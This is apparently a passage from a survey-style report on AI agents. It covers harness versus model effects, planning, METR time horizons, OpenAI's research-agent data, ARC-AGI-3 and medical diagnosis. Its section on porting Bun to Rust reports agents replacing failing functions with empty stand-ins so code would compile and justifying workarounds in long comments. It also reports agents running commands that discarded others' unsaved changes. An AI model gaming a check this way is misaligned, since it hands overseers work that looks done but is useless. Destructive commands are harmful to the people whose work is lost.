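Researchers disagree about how much the harness contributes. Some expect hand-built harnesses to matter less as models learn to plan and correct their own work. METR's measurements fit this expectation. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor Codex was significantly better than METR's own general harnesses. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a plain ReAct loop in 50.7 per cent of random resamples of the data. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent. However, METR ran its tasks without human input, whereas people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively.

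Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness often affects performance more than the model does. They reason that a model by itself retains nothing from one step to the next and receives only what the harness includes in the context. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but it still relies on the harness to report them so that it can recover. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 software repairs, running each combination twice. Moving from a minimal harness to a full one raised GLM-5.1's score from 52.5 to 65.5 per cent, GPT-5.4's from 55.0 to 63.5, and Kimi K2.6's from 52.0 to 60.5. Within any one harness, the models were at most 5 points apart. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

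That ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses are compared. Zhang and colleagues chose three models because they were close together on a leaderboard, which keeps the variance between models small. They also built the minimal harness without retries, context compression or error recovery, which makes the variance between harnesses large. Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of analysis on five openly available models of various sizes in five harnesses already in use. The harness and its fit with particular models together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores on the medical tasks. The rest came from the models and from differences between repeated runs. A study could make either factor dominate by including a very weak model or a very poor harness.

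The repeated runs deserve more attention than they usually get. An agent that attempts the same task twice may succeed once and fail once, so some apparent harness effects are chance. Liu and Han therefore compared changing the harness with simply running the same system again. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks at the median. Changing the harness also changed 13 per cent, while changing the model changed 26 per cent. The table gives the percentage of the larger set of tasks that each combination solved, averaged over two runs where Liu and Han repeated the test:

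| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 of the tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 95.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 70.9 | 79.3 | 81.8 | 93.1 |
| OpenCode | 66.6 | 70.1 | 83.6 | 93.4 |

The strongest model beats the weakest by more than 20 points in every row, while most differences between harnesses within a column are small. OpenCode's lower score with Qwen3.8-27B is a real harness effect, but it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. No harness was best overall. Tests with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on spreadsheets and data analysis gave similar results. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) also found little difference between harnesses on 36 long AI research tasks, where three models kept the same ranking in every harness setting. But *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness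 can reverse the order of models within a benchmark.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a much larger effect on general research questions that require an agent to browse, read files and calculate. On the harder questions, excluding attempts affected by a software fault, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 per cent in a ReAct loop and 84 per cent in a harness with separate planning, acting and rating roles. But the ReAct version had a web browser, while the other harnesses had a search tool and a text editor instead, so the 28-point gap reflects the tools as well as the loop. Opus improved on its ReAct score by almost the same amount in two quite different harnesses that shared the same tools, which suggests that the tools account for much of the gap.

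Starace, like Hu and colleagues, switched off the models' written reasoning. This may have made the harness look more important, because planning steps and specialised sub-agents can partly replace reasoning the model would otherwise do itself. A small test by Liu and Han weakly supports this explanation. Without written reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lost 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but none in the two more elaborate harnesses. The test had only 45 tasks, so 11 points is a difference of about five tasks.

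Better models need less from a harness on some tasks but not on others. On software repairs, Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. But when models had to write whole programs, only the newest ones consistently benefited from OpenCode. Elaborate harnesses seem to help most when a task is hard for the model but the model is good enough to use the extra help. As models improve, they need less help with repairs and become able to use it on larger projects.

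The model is still the main source of generality. The same harness can serve a shop, a laboratory or a software company with little change, because the knowledge of suppliers, chemistry or code is in the model. Connecting AlphaZero's network to Codex's harness would achieve nothing, since the network can't read a tool description or write a request. The whole system determines what the model's general ability can accomplish, as Fable 5's results on the PDF documents show. But most of the benefit of the tools and software comes from a general tool such as a shell, access to the right information, and reliable feedback when something fails. Once these basics are in place, more engineering often adds little to the success rate. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5's scores with a year-old release of Claude Code and with the current one differed by at most one task.

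The choice of harness can also affect cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran Qwen 3.6 Plus on 50 programming tasks in several harnesses. It solved 48 per cent of them in Goose and 50 per cent in OpenCode, but used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode. Part of this gap may come from how the harnesses count tokens. Liu and Han, who calculated costs from each run's tokens and the vendor's prices, found differences between harnesses ranging from under 10 per cent to a factor of four, depending on the model.

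## How does an agent turn an abstract instruction into sub-tasks?

Tools and a harness let an agent act, but somebody still has to tell it what to achieve. The owner of the sandwich shop gives the newsvendor formula two prices and a distribution of demand, and nothing else can affect the answer. The instruction "keep this shop profitable" contains no numbers, so the agent has to work out what it means and which tasks would achieve it.

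Anything the owner leaves out of a formula counts as zero. Suppose some customers who find an empty shelf never come back, which costs the owner an average of 0.70 in later profit for each missed sale. A missed sale then costs 1.50 instead of 0.80, so the right quantile is 1.50/(1.50 + 1.20), or about 0.56, and the best order rises from 90 to about 106. The formula's answer stays at 90 until the owner adds the 0.70. An agent may raise the matter without a prompt, because people have written a great deal about customers who don't come back, but it would still have to guess the amount.

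### Learning what people usually mean

A model trained only to predict text may continue the prompt "Write a polite reply to this supplier" with another similar instruction, since instructions often come in lists. Training on examples of good responses partly corrects this.

Developers then collect comparisons. The model writes several responses to a request x, and a person picks the better of two. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each response a score r. Its training reduces the loss

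−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

Here y₊ is the response the person preferred, y₋ is the other one, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If y₊ scores 1.2 and y₋ scores 0.4, the reward model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.17. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model with the score as its reward, usually with a penalty for differing too much from its earlier behaviour.

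The effect of this training can outweigh a large difference in model size. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

Comparisons between responses can teach a model requirements that people leave out of their requests. A person who asks for a shorter email doesn't say to keep the delivery date, but a rater will mark down a version that drops it. After training on many such judgments, the model tends to preserve the important facts in other documents too.

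In this way, the model learns an average over many raters and requests. The owner of this shop may want a modest profit and the same staff as last year, but unless someone has written that down, the agent will assume a more typical goal. Training on tasks with automatic checks has a different weakness, as it can favour whichever reading of an instruction is easiest to satisfy.

### Methods written in advance

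The idea of breaking a goal into parts is much older than language models. Since the 1970s, researchers have built planners around hierarchical task networks, which divide a large task into smaller ones until each is an action the system can carry out directly. A person writes the methods for dividing the tasks. Each method specifies a task, a condition and the steps that replace the task when the condition holds.

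For the task "restock sandwiches", a shop might have two methods:

- If the usual supplier can deliver tomorrow, calculate the quantity, place the order and file the confirmation.
- If the usual supplier can't deliver but another approved supplier can, compare the approved suppliers' prices, calculate the quantity, and order from the cheapest.

The planner takes the first task on its list and looks for a method whose condition holds. It replaces the task with the method's steps and repeats this until only actions remain. If it cannot continue, it goes back to an earlier choice and tries another method.

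Methods greatly reduce the number of plans a planner has to search. With 20 possible actions, there are about ten trillion sequences of ten steps. If the methods leave only four decisions with three options each, the planner has 81 plans to consider. Methods can also capture a good deal of expertise. Bridge Baron, a program that planned its card play this way, won a world championship for computer bridge in 1997. But if no approved supplier can deliver, the shop's planner reports failure, because nobody wrote a method for finding a new one.

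### Sub-tasks invented during the work

An agent built on a language model writes its own methods as it goes. The model's training text includes project plans, recipes, repair manuals and arguments about how to organise things, so it can usually break a task into sensible steps even if no programmer anticipated that task. Wissuchek and Zschech give the example of managing a meeting, which a model can divide into scheduling the participants, setting an agenda, transcribing and summarising the discussion, listing what people agreed to do, and following up. The list is text in the model's context, so the model can drop a step or add one when a result is disappointing.

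However, no planner has checked such a list of sub-tasks, and a longer list gives the agent more chances to fail. If a job has ten sub-tasks and the agent gets each right with a probability of 0.9, the job succeeds 35 per cent of the time. If a reliable check catches every failure and the agent can retry each failed sub-task once, the figure rises to 90 per cent, assuming the second try is as likely to work as the first. The agent is therefore much more likely to finish a long job if it can split the work into sub-tasks that can be checked.

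The agent can also give sub-tasks to sub-agents. Each sub-agent starts with only the information in its assignment and standing instructions, so the first agent now has the same problem its owner had of putting what it wants into words.

Choosing good intermediate steps may be a separate skill from carrying them out. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven openly available models on 1,040 formal planning questions of eight types. Some questions are local, such as whether an action is possible now or what it would change. Others concern the whole problem, such as whether a state can be reached, or which facts are landmarks, meaning that they must become true at some point in every successful plan. Landmarks are natural sub-goals. For example, to sell hot soup, the shop must at some point have something to heat it with.

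The answers fitted a model with two abilities better than a model with one:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

The probability p of a right answer depends on a system's two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and on how much of each the question demands, b₁ and b₂. Because the formula multiplies two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A system with a 0.95 probability of getting the local part right and a 0.2 probability for the other part answers correctly 19 per cent of the time, and perfecting the local part would only raise this to 20 per cent.

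Larger models and longer written reasoning improved the local ability but hardly changed the ability to deal with reachability and landmarks. Huang and colleagues also gave the models a harness with files for recording visited states and dead ends, but seven of the eight models that could use it were no more accurate overall than with ordinary written reasoning. A prompt that asked for landmarks and reachable states helped most of the Qwen models on these questions but made all three Gemma models worse.

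This is suggestive, but the largest of these models has 27 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial ones. The second ability also improved predictions of unseen answers only slightly, from 84.7 to 86.1 per cent correct. And much of a model's skill at dividing up real work presumably comes from training text about similar projects, which is of little use in a formal puzzle.

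### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

One unusually well-documented example of a very large job is the translation of Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Zig leaves the programmer to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler reports many of these mistakes as errors before the program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), explains how Claude agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so this is an insider's account of the company's own product.

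The goal fits in a sentence, and Sumner uses "Claude, rewrite Bun in Rust" as a heading, but did not simply type it in and hope. The job ran as about 50 workflows, each a loop in which agents took items from a list, did the work, had it reviewed and applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. The main sub-tasks were these:

| Sub-task | What the agents did | What checked the result |
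|---|---|---|
| Translation guide | Claude wrote up three hours of discussion with Sumner about which Rust patterns should replace which Zig patterns | Reviewing agents and Sumner |
| Memory table | Agents traced every field of every data structure and proposed how long its memory should last | Two reviewing agents, then Sumner |
| Trial | Agents translated three files | Two reviewing agents per file, using the original and the guide |
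| Translation | Agents translated all 1,448 files | Two reviewing agents per file |
| Compilation | Agents worked through about 16,000 errors, one package of code at a time | The Rust compiler and two reviewing agents |
| Basic commands | Agents collected the crash reports from each command and fixed the causes | The commands themselves and two reviewing agents |
| Tests | Agents fixed failing tests, first on one machine and then on every supported platform | Bun's existing test suite |

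The agents took their sub-tasks from the compiler's error messages in one stage and from failing tests in another. Nobody could have listed these sub-tasks in advance. A hierarchical planner would have needed a method for each kind of error, whereas the agents read the messages and worked out repairs.

The reviewers ran in separate contexts. They received the changes without the writer's reasoning, along with instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the translated code compiled and looked plausible but freed memory that another library was still using and would later free again. A reviewer spotted the fault, and it was fixed before the merge.

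The first attempt at translating everything went wrong within about two minutes. One agent ran a command that set aside everyone's unsaved changes, another ran one that restored them, and a third command then discarded them. Sumner had Claude change the workflow to forbid such commands.

Later, when asked to get all the packages to compile, the agents began replacing the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which makes a program compile but leaves it useless. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. A human colleague would have understood that compiling was a step towards a working program. The agents had the same information, since a working program was the goal of the whole project, but there was an easier way to complete the sub-task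 as it was worded.

Sumner made most of the large decisions, including leaving Zig, choosing Rust over C++ or stricter house rules, and translating everything at once instead of piece by piece. Sumner also chose the order of the main stages and decided that the new code should closely resemble the old so that the team could still maintain it. During the run, Sumner read the agents' output and, when something was wrong, usually changed the workflow that had produced the code instead of fixing the code by hand. Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running. On one Linux system they made almost 1.4 million individual checks, and the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests.

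The run cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, though nobody would have paid for that. The new version fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version. Claude Code has used it since June, and Willison (2026), a developer outside the company, found the version number of the unreleased Bun inside an ordinary copy of Claude Code.

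The port also introduced 19 known regressions, faults that the old version did not have, although every test had passed. One arose because an agent had set a limit to a placeholder value of 64 and left a note to put in the proper value in a later phase. That sub-task was never done, and none of the checks depended on it. The placeholder cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

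The Bun rewrite is strong evidence that agents can complete a job that takes thousands of small steps, but the instruction was unusually complete. The old program defined the right behaviour in almost every situation, and passing the test suite was close to the kind of objective a narrow optimiser has. By contrast, an agent told to keep a shop profitable has no earlier version of the shop to copy.

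### Asking or guessing

The three hours of discussion before the port settled many questions that the agents would otherwise have had to guess at. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such an exchange helps. The researchers had a language model rewrite the descriptions of real software problems from SWE-bench Verified to leave out important details. Some agents then received the full description, some received only the shortened one, and some received the shortened one and could question a simulated user, another language model that had the full text.

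Asking for missing details raised the success rate by as much as 74 per cent compared with guessing, a relative gain that would take an agent from 20 per cent to about 35. But the models had trouble telling incomplete descriptions from complete ones and recognising when they needed to ask. An agent that doesn't notice a gap fills it with an unstated assumption, which the user may discover only in the finished work.

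The study's design probably makes asking questions look more useful than it would be in practice. The simulated user replies at once, and always has the missing detail because the researchers removed it from the original text. A real shop owner has other things to do and may never have thought about how much profit to give up to keep a loyal supplier. Even so, a short exchange at the start takes little time compared with hours of work on the wrong problem.

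### How long a task can agents finish?

People now give agents quite large tasks. According to OpenAI, more than 70 per cent of Codex users in May 2026 requested at least one task that would take a person over an hour. That figure includes users whose requests Codex did not complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures completion. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear criterion of success that a program can check. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

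P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. If h is 4 hours and β is 0.6, the agent should succeed at 77 per cent of one-hour tasks and 23 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon would be only about 48 minutes, so how capable the agent seems depends heavily on the success rate chosen.

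The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

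The test can no longer reliably measure the best models. METR (2026) expanded its task set in January 2026 but acknowledged that the set still had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. When METR added results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A horizon of 16 hours does not mean an agent can do two days of an employee's work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people who set the times had no previous knowledge of the project, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to an established employee's. Most jobs also involve other people and produce work that isn't scored automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. In these tests, METR has already done much of the work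 of turning an abstract aim into a precise task before the agent begins.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has studied the assignments that its own researchers give to agents, which are closer to ordinary work. The company published two reports under the same main title. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*, appeared in September, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November estimates of how often agents finished without human intervention:

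| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If typical tasks in the two groups take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the October agents' 50 per cent horizon on METR's curve is a little over two hours. That is far below the 16 hours at which METR's own tasks become too easy. The comparison is rough because the two organisations define tasks and success differently, but the gap fits METR's warning about tidy tasks. A researcher's request often depends on earlier conversations, unwritten habits and a large body of existing code.

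Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for inference and serving, which means running finished models and delivering their output to users. In TechRadar, Udinmwen (2026) describes this inference and serving work as complex coding tasks. One plausible reason for the gap is that monitoring breaks up into short, similar checks, while a change to serving code has to fit a large system and keep it fast. Because success varies so much by task, an overall average like 46 per cent is a poor guide to any particular assignment.

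OpenAI cautioned that the improvement since March may not all come from better agents, because researchers may also have learned what to delegate. In the September study, another AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and some of these interventions probably supplied facts missing from the original request. The success rates also don't account for the time researchers spend checking the work or the damage done by unnoticed failures.

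Researchers evidently find the agents valuable anyway. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. A success rate below one half is less of a problem when a researcher can run several agents at once and discard what doesn't work. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at the busiest point of an average day.

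Anthropic's measure is more directly relevant to abstract instructions. It counts Claude as leading a task if Claude completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, according to The Rundown AI. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The measure weights tasks by how long they would take people. It also relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so the results call for caution.

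People still make most of the largest decisions. In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. The company said people set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Staff interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

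## How does an agent act when it does not know the facts or the rules?

An agent can divide a goal into sensible sub-tasks and still not know why sales fell last week, or whether a discount would bring customers back. It can face four kinds of uncertainty, which require different responses.

| Kind | Example from the sandwich shop | What resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance outcomes | How many people will want a sandwich tomorrow | Waiting until tomorrow |
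| Hidden facts | Whether the supplier has already sent today's delivery | Looking or asking |
| Unknown rules | How a lower price affects demand | Trying it, or learning from those who have |
| Unclear goals | How much profit the owner would give up to keep a loyal supplier | Asking the owner |

Narrow optimisers handle chance and hidden facts very well if people supply the possibilities in advance. The newsvendor formula takes the distribution of demand as an input. A poker program can't see its opponents' cards, but the rules determine what they might be. In Texas hold'em, once a player has received two cards, an opponent's hand must be one of 1,225 pairs, and a program can keep track of how likely each pair is as the betting goes on. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat elite professionals in six-player games.

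Unknown rules are harder for a narrow optimiser to handle, but not impossible. MuZero learned chess without being given the rules, though it needed an enormous number of practice games, and a shop can't repeat the same day that many times. A narrow optimiser doesn't face unclear goals, because its designers set the objective. An agent may have to deal with both unknown rules and unclear goals in a single job.

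### When is it worth finding out?

Partial observability means that a system cannot observe everything that determines what its actions will do. The system can hold a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the environment, and update that belief as evidence arrives.

Suppose the shop's card reader stops working. Based on past breakdowns, the probability is 0.7 that the cause is fault A, a damaged cable, and 0.3 that it is fault B, a corrupted program. The right repair takes 10 minutes. Trying the wrong one first adds 60 minutes. A 5-minute test shows which fault it is.

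- Repairing A first takes 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 70 = 28 minutes on average.
- Repairing B first takes 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 70 = 52 minutes.
- Testing first always takes 5 + 10 = 15 minutes.

The test saves 13 minutes on average, although it fixes nothing. Knowing the fault reduces the average repair from 28 minutes to 10, so the test would be worth doing even if it took 17 minutes. Decision theorists call this 18-minute reduction the value of the information. The value would be zero if both faults needed the same repair, because the result couldn't change what anyone did next.

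If p is the probability of fault A, repairing A without a test takes 10 + 60(1 − p) minutes on average. This is less than 15 only if p is above about 0.92. An overconfident agent can therefore lose time by skipping the test. If it believes p is 0.95, it will expect to finish in 13 minutes, but if p is actually 0.7, it will take 28 minutes on average.

Real tests make mistakes. If this one gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, a result of "A" raises the probability of fault A from 0.7 to

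(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.95

This is Bayes' rule. The numerator is the chance that the fault is A and the test result is "A", and the denominator is the total chance of that result. A result of "B" lowers the probability of A to about 0.21. Following the test leads to the wrong repair one time in ten, so the average time is 5 + 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 21 minutes, which is still better than guessing.

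The card reader's fault stays the same while the technician looks for it. Stock levels and suppliers' prices change between one look and the next, so a system also has to carry its belief forward. After taking action a and observing o, its new belief b′ is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o)

The sum combines the old belief b with the world model's transition probabilities to give the probability of reaching state s′, not yet accounting for the new observation. The rest of the formula applies Bayes' rule, as before.

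The same arithmetic can cover unknown rules if someone lists the possible rules and gives each a probability, but the list is hard to write. A language model can usually suggest what might be wrong with a card reader, or why customers stop coming, even if no designer entered those explanations. It seldom writes out the probabilities, so experiments are needed to find out whether it tests its explanations sensibly.

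### Games without instructions

The most direct experiment on unknown rules is a set of video games that come without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how the foundation built them. Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet started the foundation, which runs prize competitions for systems that can solve unfamiliar puzzles.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The foundation's prompt for language models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but doesn't define winning. The player has to discover what the objects are, what the keys do and which state completes the level. In later levels, it has to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

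The designers excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go" from the games. They relied only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and collide. They also aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts, except for some easy opening levels. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it. There are 25 public games and two private sets of 55, which are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

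The score measures how many actions a player needs. If people need h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the level is worth

S = (h / a)²

up to a ceiling that stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Here h comes from the median performer among the testers who finished the level, or the better half's slower neighbour when the number is even. Thinking is free, but an agent that needs twice as many actions as people earns only 25 per cent of the credit. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so an agent that completes the first three with twice the human number of actions scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10 per cent. A low score can therefore hide a fair amount of progress.

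OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games, so a score of 100 per cent is well above that of an ordinary person.

Language models did badly at these games when the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on the private set reserved for testing commercial models. A small specialised network had scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games in an early preview in 2025. It used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried as many of those as it could.

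The scores then rose very quickly. The figures below come from the launch paper, ARC Prize's table of results, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on the foundation's December announcement.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness (%) | Harness that keeps reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | |
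| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard harness, 81.2 per cent. Because ARC Prize had little time, it tested Opus 5 at only one reasoning-effort setting (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), so that model's score of 30.2 per cent may understate what it could do.

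### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra played the same private games in both harnesses, and the large difference came from what it could retain. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

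OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. After every move, the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is room for at most 42 full pictures of the game at 4,096 cells each. When the harness kept the reasoning and condensed the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

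Under the standard harness, an agent is like a technician who tests a card reader and then forgets most of the reasoning that made the result useful. In an unfamiliar game, an agent has little to go on except its belief, meaning what it has learned about the rules.

The two headline scores for Astra also come from different effort settings. At the same "high" setting, it scored 54.8 per cent in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort turned off, it still scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, while its scores in the standard harness ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on the setting. The 99.9 per cent run, which had better memory, also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the best standard run.

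The higher score, which OpenAI gave when it announced Astra, is the better guide to how well Astra can discover rules in an ordinary product, where the harness normally keeps the model's reasoning. The lower score is also useful because it measures how well a model can decide what to write down for a successor that has only its notes, a skill people also need when they hand over a job at the end of a shift.

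A harness may supply the answers as well as the memory. In the foundation's early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on one game by itself and 97.1 per cent with a harness that researchers had developed on a few of the public games. On another game it scored zero with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that specially engineered harnesses show how well people have understood the games they worked on. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet has since distinguished such harnesses from general settings that any customer can use, which he accepts. By that distinction, the Provider Adapter is acceptable.

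### How the agents find the rules

Good players of these games, human or not, do something like a scientist's work. They guess what an action does, try it, and revise the guess. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness that makes the steps explicit:

1. The model decides which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter.
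2. It writes the suspected rules as a program that predicts the next picture.
3. The harness compares the program's predictions with what has happened in the game so far.
4. If they agree, the model plans its moves inside the program. If they don't, it changes the program.

The score of about 99 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because games with poor results were rerun with a second model and the better score was kept. The public games are also easier than the private ones. The method is still a clear example of an agent building a world model during a task, whereas MuZero needed long training to learn one.

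Astra does much of this unprompted. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for its notes, recording where things were and what order to move them in. When another harness gave it a place to run code, it wrote software for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against the screen.

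*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that takes a similar approach, using an openly available model on a single graphics card. The agent tests each hypothesis with a short batch of actions and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. It scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. The files serve the same purpose as retained reasoning, with the advantage that a person can read them.

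This kind of play needs few actions. In the Provider Adapter, Astra at its "max" setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation now finds that leading models, once they grasp the mechanics, usually play about as efficiently as people. It had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even when they succeeded.

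Two smaller models, by contrast, can find a rule when given the evidence but mostly fail when they have to collect it themselves. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scores 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test whose puzzles come with worked examples, but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1 and 5.81 per cent on the same tests. Poor memory may explain part of the gap, and we can't rule this out because ARC Prize's table doesn't specify the harness used for each score.

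It is also unclear how much of the leading models' success comes from practice on similar games. The foundation believes that such practice helped models with its earlier puzzles. One version of Gemini 3 correctly used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. Kaliaperumal's comparison with the independent puzzle set Witness raised the same suspicion about Opus 5. Models are unlikely to have memorised particular answers to the private games of ARC-AGI-3, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games of the same general type.

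A bigger reservation about putting such an agent in charge of a shop is that the games contain no chance. An action that opens a door today will open it tomorrow, so one good experiment can settle a question. In a shop, demand varies from day to day. Suppose the shop lowers its price to find out whether average demand rises by 5 sandwiches a day. If daily demand is spread evenly between 50 and 150, the shop would need about 270 days at each price to distinguish that increase clearly from ordinary variation. Better reasoning can't remove that wait, although data from other shops might shorten it.

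The games' goals are also more clearly defined than the shop's. A game has a hidden winning condition, and the game signals when the player has met it. In the shop, the agent cannot learn what the owner wants by experimenting on customers.

### Choosing medical tests

Medical diagnosis is like the card-reader problem, but with thousands of possible causes. The disease is unknown at first, and every question or test takes time, costs money or causes discomfort. Ordinary medical exam questions don't require gathering information, because they present all the relevant findings at once.

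Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO has to ask for the facts it lacks. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each begins with a short description of the patient. The system can then ask questions, order tests (each with a price) or commit to a diagnosis. Another language model with access to the full case reveals only what the system requests.

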